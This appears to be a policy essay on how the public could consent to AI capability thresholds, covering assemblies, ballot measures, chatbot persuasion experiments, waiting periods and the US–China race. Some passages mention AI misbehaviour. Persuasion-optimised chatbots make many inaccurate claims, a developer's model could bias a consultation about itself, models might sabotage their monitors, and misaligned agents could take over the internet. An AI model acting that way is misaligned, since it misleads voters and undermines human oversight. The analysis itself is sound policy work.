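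LEXIMIN is vulnerable because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. An algorithm that only holds down the highest chance resists lies well but can leave many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. In its basic form, it looks for the lottery that minimises

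highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance.

Goldilocks came close to the best possible result on both counts on data from real assemblies, but in the example above it would reduce the liar's chance only from 100% to about 77%. Recruiting more volunteers would help more, since a few non-graduates who really are worried would make the liar much less valuable. Organisers could also check claims about education, though not claims about opinions.

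Bribery is another risk. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that drawing from as many valid panels as possible makes the result harder to predict, so a briber can't easily tell in advance whom to approach. All this research relies on theory and simulation, so it shows what a determined liar could gain but not how many volunteers actually lie.

### Money in the campaign

AI companies and their executives spent heavily on the 2026 US elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and opposed state AI laws. Greg Brockman of OpenAI personally gave it tens of millions of dollars, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports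 AI safeguards.

American companies could spend just as freely on a referendum. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending money to influence most referendums. Britain caps referendum spending, but campaigners can evade the cap. In the 2016 referendum, Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union, spent almost £500,000 over its £7 million limit by working with another group and not declaring that group's spending as its own. The Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave £61,000 in 2018, but the referendum result stood.

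Researchers long believed that spending was more effective at defeating ballot measures than at passing them. Elisabeth Gerber argued in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups can often block measures they dislike but struggle to pass measures they want. This makes sense if unsure voters tend to vote no, because opponents then need only create doubt.

*Financing Direct Democracy* (2011), by John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser, challenged this view. Supporters of a measure tend to spend most when they expect to lose, so heavy spending can accompany defeat without causing it. The researchers studied Californian initiatives from 1976 to 2004 using a statistical method designed to correct for this, and found that spending by either side had a strong effect.

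In California, companies that spent heavily on ballot measures have both won and lost. CalMatters reports that Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 on a winning campaign for Proposition 22, which exempted them from having to treat their drivers as employees. In 2010, the utility PG&E spent about $46 million on a measure to make it harder for towns to set up competing public utilities, but lost to opponents who had almost no money.

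If Gerber is right, a law that makes developers wait for a yes vote would have them spend on the side where money has less effect. If the later study is right, the wording of the question would give the public little protection from a well-funded campaign.

### Two ballot measures about children

A company can also defeat a measure without persuading anyone to vote no. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to protect children from chatbots. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had backed the bill and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The group's chief executive, Jim Steyer, then filed a ballot initiative to ban children from using certain chatbots and let families claim damages for harm.

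OpenAI filed a rival initiative on 5 December. It largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed, which required chatbot companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and to remind people that they were talking to an AI. Under both initiatives, if both passed, only the one with more yes votes would take effect. If 58% of voters had approved Steyer's measure and 61% had approved OpenAI's, only OpenAI's weaker rules would have become law, even though most voters had also approved the stricter ones.

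The clauses may have reached further, since Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* describes them as covering any other AI safety measure on the same ballot. If so, a popular measure about children could have cancelled Alexander Oldham's AI Safety Commission, which had nothing to do with children. OpenAI's initiative also required a two-thirds vote of the legislature to amend it, while Steyer's required only a majority.

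The two sides merged their initiatives in January 2026. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and stop chatbots from simulating romance with children. It dropped Steyer's ban on children using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. As of April, OpenAI was the only funder of the campaign committee and had pledged $10 million, according to *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*, an encyclopedia entry on the committee. A parent who relied on endorsements could have seen the committee's name next to that of a respected children's charity and missed OpenAI's role.

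Other child safety groups objected. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, argued that the protections were too narrow, that the measure limited families' ability to sue, and that it let a company write the rules for harms it was responsible for. Decrypt reported that more than two dozen organisations asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure and dissolve its committee while legislators worked on a bill.

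Voters never decided the matter, because neither Steyer's original initiative nor the one filed for OpenAI gathered enough signatures. On 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. It requires age checks, parental controls and crisis support, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable steps against several kinds of harmful output. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations, and Anthropic obtained an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18, Forlini reports. The prospect of an expensive ballot fight may have given OpenAI and Common Sense more influence over the law, though outsiders can't easily tell how much.

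A developer could try to block a strict capability threshold by sponsoring a looser one with a clause that cancels the stricter one. Voters who wanted any limit at all would tend to approve both. Switzerland reduces this problem when a ballot includes both an initiative and parliament's counter-proposal. Voters can approve both and choose, in a separate question, which should take effect if both pass.

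### How well chatbots persuade

Campaigns can now use AI to debate each voter individually. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published the two largest studies of how well this works. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade each person of an assigned position. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after.

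On average, the models moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by one. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than a point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier experiment, also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one, but it found none for interactive messages either.

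More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Across all models, 81% of claims were mostly accurate, but when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. A listener could hardly check 22 claims during a nine-minute conversation.

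Rules for frontier developers would not remove the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick the most persuasive of several replies, and used it to improve a small model that anyone can download. The small model then persuaded people about as well as a version of GPT-4o.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025, *Nature*) tested chatbots during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and their preferences moved by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. Political advertising typically shifts votes by less than one percentage point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In Canada's 2025 election, a chatbot raised the share of participants who intended to vote for Pierre Poilievre by 7.2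 percentage points, but by only 2.5 when it had to avoid facts and evidence.

The experiment most relevant to a threshold vote involved about 500 people and a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a chatbot supporting the measure raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points. Voters rejected the measure in November 2024. People are probably easier to persuade on ballot measures like this because they have no party or candidate to defend, and most voters would have even weaker opinions about a capability threshold.

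After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect remained in the British study and about a third in the American one. Because most of the effect fades, an attacker would get the most from conversations in the last days before a vote, when opponents also have the least time to answer.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) supports the main finding but not the advice about facts. The study tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans. In the first of its two experiments, the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier experiment with an older model had found no significant difference between AI and campaign advertisements. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, telling the models to use information did not make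 them more persuasive overall. It seemed to help some models slightly and made GPT-4.1 much less persuasive. The researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the study doesn't show how long these larger effects would last.

Experiments like these overstate what a campaign could achieve, because researchers pay people to finish the conversation. In the *Nature* study, participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moved voters by 10 points but only 5% of the electorate talked to it. If those points translated directly into votes, the overall result would shift by half a point at first and about 0.2 points a month later. Half a point would have been about enough to reverse Austria's 1978 vote on its nuclear reactor, but few referendums are that close.

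Ordinary chatbots could have a wider influence, since voters may ask them about a ballot measure without thinking of the answers as campaigning. If 30% of voters asked chatbots made by companies that wanted a yes vote, and the answers moved those voters by only 2 points, the total effect would be 0.6 points. That is more than the campaign achieved with its far more persuasive chatbot. During a vote on their own models, developers could limit their chatbots' answers about the measure to the official summary and an assembly's statement, and outsiders could check those answers.

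### AI as mediator and summariser

Organisers may also want AI to run part of the process, because people can't read a million submissions. The best-known experiment is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion. A language model drafts several statements for the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system chooses a draft with broad predicted support, the members criticise it, and the system revises it.

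According to the abstract in Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation (Habermas Machine)*, more than 5,000 participants in Britain consistently preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together. Independent judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. The revised statements included minority criticisms, and the researchers found no sign that the AI's own biases had caused the change in opinions.

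Participants chose the AI's statement over the human mediator's about 56% of the time, a modest advantage, and the mediators were randomly picked participants, not professionals. The bigger difficulty for consent is that the machine is designed to produce statements people approve of. These could hide refusals, just as a Danish panel's agreed report can, so organisers would still need to count votes.

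Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that automated summaries of mass consultations tend to lose uncommon views and make people sound more united than they are. If 200 out of 10,000 people objected to a plan for an unusual reason, a summary might group their objection under a general category or omit it. There is no international standard for testing summarization tools, and private companies control most of them.

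Organisers could catch many of these losses with little work by having people read 500 randomly chosen submissions and compare them with the summary. If 2% of people raise an objection, about ten of those submissions will mention it, and the chance that none will is less than one in 10,000. Weinberg also suggests showing participants how the system classified what they wrote, so that they can correct any errors.

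Models may also favour some values over others. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or individualist than any of the societies surveyed, and the models tended to show less moral diversity than people do. This doesn't prove that they would distort a summary, since a model can report a view it would not express itself. But a global consultation would have to test for such distortion, especially in countries whose values differ most from the models'.

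### When a developer's model asks about the developer

Landemore's plan to consult the world through chatbots would give the chatbots' developers a conflict of interest. If Company C used its model to ask people whether the company should cross a threshold, it would control the wording, the follow-up questions and the summary. The model could also change people's opinions while recording them, even if nobody at the company ordered this. For example, a model trained on its developer's documents might describe the company's safeguards more fully than its failures.

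Landemore suggests having several models debate the results, which would leave a record of their disagreements. But the competing companies behind those models may all want permission to build more capable AI. Their models could disagree about Company C and still lean towards crossing the threshold.

Organisers could measure the bias by assigning people at random to Company C's model, a rival's model or a human interviewer. With about 4,800 people in each group, they could detect a difference of 2 percentage points between any two groups when opinion is evenly split. The human interviews matter most because comparing the models with them would reveal a bias that all the models share. Even so, a public body should run the consultation and keep the original answers. Neither Model M nor a closely related model should summarise voters' views on whether Model M might sabotage its monitors.

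### A hundred members or millions of voters

The companies spent $200 million on Proposition 22, or roughly $12 for each of about 17 million votes cast. With the same money, they could have offered a $2 million bribe to each member of a 100-person assembly. Bribery is a crime, but a small group with real power would be an attractive target for someone willing to break the law.

Organisers can protect 100 members from manipulation in ways that would be impossible with 17 million voters. They can keep members' names private until the end, record every contact with lobbyists, give both sides equal time and provide staff to check suspicious claims. A secret ballot makes bribery less useful, because the briber can't confirm how a member voted. In a mass campaign, voters hear whatever anyone can afford to tell them, true or not, and nobody can give them all a balanced briefing.

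The voting rule affects how much a few corrupt members could achieve. If only 45% of a well-informed public would support crossing a threshold, planting ten yes-voters in an assembly of 100 would raise the chance of a majority in favour from about 13% to about 50%. Under a two-thirds rule, the chance of approval would be about one in 3,000 even with the planted voters.

An assembly that can refuse a crossing but must send any other result to the voters would be even harder for a developer to exploit. The developer could get its proposal onto the ballot by winning over 34 of the 100 members, but it would still need a supermajority of the public. A rival company or a foreign government could stop the developer more easily, because it would need only 67 members' votes to refuse the crossing.

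## Giving the verdict force in law, in time and across borders

There would be little reason to seek a public verdict on a capability threshold unless somebody had to obey it. Developers would have to obey if the law made their permission to proceed depend on the result. Without such a law, the public would be relying on a government's duty to reply, a company's promise or politicians' fear of losing votes.

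### What makes a verdict binding

In November 1980, Oregon's voters passed a law of the strongest kind. It bars the state from licensing a nuclear power plant until a federally licensed permanent store for the waste exists and Oregonians have approved the plant in a statewide vote. A similar law on AI would bar a developer from using a model that crosses the threshold until voters had agreed.

Montana's voters gave themselves a similar power over nuclear plants in 1978, but the state legislature repealed it in 2021. A public right to refuse a crossing would be safer in a constitution, or in a law that only voters can weaken, as Alexander Oldham proposed for California.

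The United States has never held a national referendum, but Congress has made regulations depend on a vote. Under a 1935 law, the government could require inspections at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Currin v. Wallace* (1939). Giving a citizens' assembly the final decision would be harder, because the Constitution limits how officials with significant federal power can be appointed and does not allow selection by lottery. Congress could probably avoid the problem by letting an agency decide and requiring it to follow the assembly's recommendation or explain publicly why it did not.

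A state could act without Congress, unless Congress passed a law overriding the state's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. If Congress set a ceiling instead, a vote by Californians to stop a crossing could have no legal effect.

A duty to respond is weaker, because politicians still decide. The German-speaking community of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, created one in 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens chooses topics and sets up assemblies drawn by lot. The regional parliament has to debate each assembly's recommendations with its members and give reasons for any it rejects. This makes it harder to ignore an assembly quietly, but a government determined to let a developer proceed could still do so by giving its reasons.

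Companies can also promise to obey the verdict. Facebook tried this in 2009, when it let users vote on changes to its policies and promised to treat the result as binding if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012 it asked them whether to abolish the system. About 670,000 people voted and 88% wanted to keep it, but Facebook had a billion users, so the vote needed 300 million to count, and Facebook abolished the system. The turnout rule is therefore the first thing to check when asking a developer to hold a vote among its users.

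The most prominent promise on AI safety gives the public no role. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It asks the companies for four layers of checks, including evaluation by outsiders and supervision by an independent board, but a moral obligation gives nobody grounds to sue if the companies don't comply. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

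Political pressure can be enough to give a verdict force when a whole country has voted. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was legally advisory, and most members of parliament had wanted to stay, but parliament still took the country out. An assembly of 100 people can't put politicians' seats at risk in the same way. South Korea's reactor poll had force because the president had publicly promised beforehand to follow its result.

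### How often governments do what mini-publics recommend

The broadest evidence comes from the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), which collected 289 cases of mini-publics and similar exercises. It had data on what governments did afterwards for only 55 of them. In 76% of these, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. They carried out all of the recommendations in 36% and none in 11%.

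These figures look much better than the record of the French climate convention, but they probably overstate how often governments act on recommendations, because officials have more reason to report what they did when they did a lot. More than half of the recommendations were acted on in 42 of the 55 cases. Depending on what happened in the other 234, the true share of such cases could be anywhere from 15% to 96%. Most of the cases also dealt with local or regional matters, such as town planning, on which the authority that asked the question could act alone.

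Counting adopted proposals also overstates an assembly's influence when the government had already planned to do what the assembly suggested. *Cherry-picking Participation* (Font et al., 2018) examined what happened to 571 proposals from participatory processes in Spain, most of them not from mini-publics. Authorities were more likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, did not challenge existing policy and had support inside the local administration.

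A refusal to let a frontier developer proceed would usually fail all three of Font's conditions. It would cost a powerful company a great deal, contradict the policy of a government that wants to lead in AI, and have opponents inside that government. The general rate of adoption is therefore a poor guide to how a government would treat a "no" on AI, and the obligation to respect one needs to be in place before the public is consulted.

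### Months of deliberation and a 14-day wait

None of the procedures in the earlier cases was quick:

| Procedure | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | South Korea's reactors, 2017 | About 3 months |
| Lay panel | Cambridge's DNA board, 1976–77 | About 5 months |
| Citizens' assembly | France's climate convention, 2019–20 | About 9 months |
| Referendum by petition | California's AI initiative, filing to election day | 11 months |
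| Assembly, then referendum | British Columbia, 2004–05 | 16 months |
| Assembly, then referendum | Ireland on abortion, 2016–18 | 19 months |

AI companies work on a much shorter timetable. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, then GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 before the end of that year. Amodei thinks AI has advanced far faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build the next generation. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A process that began that month and took as long as Ireland's would end in April 2028, well after that period.

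The 14-day wait that Amodei offered on Anthropic's behalf on 30 November is tiny by comparison. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reproduces the promise, which covers only research on making later models more capable. The company may still release the new model or use it for other work. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and it ends after two weeks whether or not anybody outside the company has formed a view.

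Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calculates how much delay 14-day waits would add. If six more generations of models separate us from one that nobody can stop, six waits would add 84 days, assuming Anthropic makes no progress during them. Amodei wants the law to require longer waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend them substantially. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

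Amodei is cautious about acting alone because of how much of its lead a company could lose. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as calling even six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that was alone in being bound by a three-month deliberative poll could lose its whole lead, but it would lose much less if its rivals also had to wait for the result.

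A 90-day wait is roughly as long as the South Korean poll took, so the public could give a considered answer in that time. But somebody would have to link the wait to such a poll, because under Amodei's proposal the company may proceed when the fixed period ends unless the agency extends it.

American drug law once worked similarly. Under a 1938 act, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, was not satisfied with the safety data and kept finding the application incomplete. Each finding restarted the clock, and without them the law would have let the company start selling the drug. By the end of 1961 doctors in Europe and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress changed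 the default in 1962, and a company must now wait for approval however long it takes.

Requiring consent before a crossing would change the default for AI in the same way. Voters would also get better information, because a developer that wanted a quick answer would have to hand over its records early. If permission came automatically, the developer would gain by stalling. The drawback is that good products arrive late, as drugs sometimes do, and people they would have helped suffer or die in the meantime.

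Cambridge and South Korea both stopped the work before asking people whether it should go ahead. The people they asked said yes in both cases, so stopping did not decide the matter in advance. It also took pressure off them, because they knew that nobody would finish the reactors or start the experiments while they deliberated.

A standing assembly would shorten the wait, because organisers would not need to send invitations and hold lotteries each time. Suppose auditors need 30 days with a new model, organisers take another 10 to write and check a briefing, and members meet on three weekends over the following 15 days. The assembly could then refuse a crossing on day 55 of a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait would be too short, because the auditors would not have finished.

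A popular vote would not fit into 90 days even in Switzerland, which is better prepared for referendums than any other country. The Swiss have up to four national voting days a year, with dates fixed long beforehand, but the government has to announce the questions at least four months ahead. If a yes needs the whole electorate and a no needs only the assembly, no is the only verdict the public could give within Amodei's 90 days.

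Voters can avoid that delay by authorising limits in advance. Parliaments do something like this when they set an inflation target and leave the central bank to choose interest rates every few weeks. Voters might agree that developers may use models internally as long as monitors catch 99% of sabotage attempts, and auditors could then check each model in days or weeks. This works badly for dangers that nobody foresaw. A ballot in January 2026, for example, would probably not have included a clause on agents that leave one another messages. The terms would need to require developers to stop and seek consent again when something happens that the terms do not cover.

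Advance limits seem best for steps that a developer can undo, because a mistake does little harm and waiting for consent each time would delay many models. For a step that nobody could reverse, the developer should have to wait for consent to that particular step. A standing assembly is useful in both cases, but only for saving time. It does not settle what happens while people are still deliberating, and its members may grow close to the officials and companies they deal with every month, so organisers would have to replace them regularly.

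### People outside the country that votes

About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If Americans voted to let a developer cross a threshold and the crossing went badly wrong, the other 96% would share the consequences of a decision they had no part in.

International law already gives foreigners a limited say over dangerous projects near their borders. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a government planning a project such as a nuclear plant has to notify any neighbouring country the project could harm and give people there the same chance to comment as its own citizens, though they can't veto it. If the same rule applied to AI, every country would have to be notified and consulted, because AI could harm people in any of them.

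Austria shows how little a refusal can do outside the country that makes it. It rejected its own nuclear power plant in 1978, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started up a reactor at Temelín, about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border. In January 2002 some 915,000 Austrians signed a petition to make the Czech Republic's entry into the European Union depend on closing the plant. The Czech Republic joined in 2004, and Temelín is still running. A country that refused to let its own developers cross a capability threshold could likewise still be affected by a model developed abroad.

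### Whether waiting can pay when rivals might race

Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang answer this problem by comparing the AI race to a stag hunt. They see a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. Officials and companies use the race between the countries to excuse the one between companies, so a settlement between the governments would also remove the main argument against domestic rules.

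The logic is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that Country A values the possible outcomes as follows:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country A waits | 4 | 0 |
| Country A races | 3 | 2 |

Country A does best if both countries wait and worst if it waits alone. If it thinks its rival will wait with probability p, waiting is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Waiting is better only if p is above two-thirds. Two countries that would both prefer to wait could therefore both race because neither is confident enough that the other will wait.

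If this describes the AI race, nobody has to force the countries to wait. Landemore and Tang argue that the countries need assurance, which requires verification and a witness that all sides find credible. Embedded evaluators could supply the verification, and the witness would be the world assembly that Landemore and Tang propose, independent of both developers and national governments. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise hold that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

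The result depends on the table's value of 3 for racing while the rival waits. If that value is 5 instead, Country A does better by racing whatever its rival does, even if it trusts the rival to wait. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trump appears to see the race this way. A day after Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and said, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that there could be guardrails, but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

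Trump's view is reasonable if the winner can control what it has built. Experts disagree about whether it could, and if the winner might lose control too, winning is worth much less than 5. So the two governments could honestly put different numbers in the table for the same race.

Verification can help even if Trump's numbers are right. Suppose Country A would gain 5 by racing in secret, but with probability q its rival finds out in time and races too, which leaves Country A with 2. Racing in secret is then worth 5 − 3q on average. If q is more than one-third, that is less than the 4 Country A gets from waiting. Inspectors would not have to catch every breach, but they would have to catch enough of them before anyone gained a decisive lead.

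The argument for verification is stronger than the argument for using a citizens' assembly as the witness. Lay members couldn't inspect a data centre, so they would depend on the same evaluators as everyone else. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and governments mostly accept its findings without the involvement of randomly selected citizens. An assembly might be more believable when the evidence is ambiguous, since its members would have no company or ministry to protect.

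There was little trust between governments in the autumn of 2026. Within days of Amodei's first essay, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helped China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China (Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option. Later that month, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline is a small step, but it means both governments accept that an accident in one country could matter to the other.

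Amodei argues that the United States can avoid both stopping and racing by restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would keep America far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But the size of the lead limits how much consultation is possible, since a country nine months ahead would use up its whole lead in three 3-month deliberations.

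Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks this kind of lead is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, so the United States would probably need a deal with China. He starts from the same rivalry as Trump but reaches the opposite conclusion about what to do first. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

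A ballot could let voters take the race into account by asking whether developers should hold back for as long as inspectors confirm that the main rivals are holding back too. Several American states have made a similar conditional agreement to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once states with a majority of electoral votes have joined. A conditional refusal would protect voters from the outcome they fear most, in which their own country waits and the rival doesn't, unless the inspectors missed the rival's cheating.

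### Assemblies for the whole world

A world assembly would have to work in countries where people can't safely criticise the government. In 2005 James Fishkin and colleagues ran a deliberative poll in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, in which randomly chosen residents ranked 30 proposed building projects. The local authorities went ahead with the top 12. Deliberation is possible in an authoritarian state when the subject is sewage works and roads. Voting against a technology that the national leadership considers vital would be much riskier for a Chinese participant, and organisers could not be sure that participants in China had seen an uncensored briefing.

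China has about 17% of the world's people and would get about 17 seats out of 100. If its government controlled all 17 votes and used them to oppose a proposal that needed 67, the proposal would have to win 81% of the other members. Leaving China out would avoid this, but Beijing would then have no reason to accept the assembly as a witness. Secret ballots would help, particularly if organisers published only the worldwide total.

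The first attempt at such a body, the Global Assembly, met online in late 2021 to discuss the climate. Organisers drew 100 points on a map by a lottery weighted by population. Local organisations near each point found candidates, and a second lottery picked one person for each place. The members came from 49 countries and deliberated for about 68 hours, with interpreters. They presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, but the negotiators had no obligation to read it, and an evaluation led by the political scientist Nicole Curato found little sign that it had influenced them. The organisers showed that the lottery could work worldwide, but they faced the same problem as the lay panels that no minister had asked for.

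Its successor, the Global Citizens' Assembly, is meant to be permanent. *Where everyone on Earth can take part* describes a long-term model for addressing several shared problems and features members of a 2026 assembly on food and climate, including a Ugandan dairy farmer and an indigenous leader from Colombia. The organization also lists AI governance among its topics. It had been expected to hold an assembly on AI in 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have done so.

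A related campaign seeks a formal place for ordinary people in the UN's talks on AI. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies, Field Reid and colleagues (2026) call for a system that would connect local assemblies to deliberation across borders. They published the white paper on 6 July to coincide with the opening of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (University of Sheffield, *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). Supporters of the Citizens' Track on AI include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. At the end of July the campaign sent the UN recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

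New co-chairs were preparing that second Dialogue in November. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests they use the work of the UN's new scientific panel on AI as a guide. The panel could also help a global assembly, which would need a briefing that neither Washington nor Beijing had written. But the Dialogue is a discussion forum that can't make rules for governments or companies, so even if the campaign succeeded completely, citizens would be advising a body with no power to stop a developer.

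Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to gain force by penalising countries that stay out or break the rules. They could lose diplomatic credibility, as well as access to joint safety research and favourable supplies of chips. These penalties would worry most governments, since few countries make advanced chips or train frontier models. The United States, whose developers are closest to the thresholds, would worry least because American companies design most of the chips.
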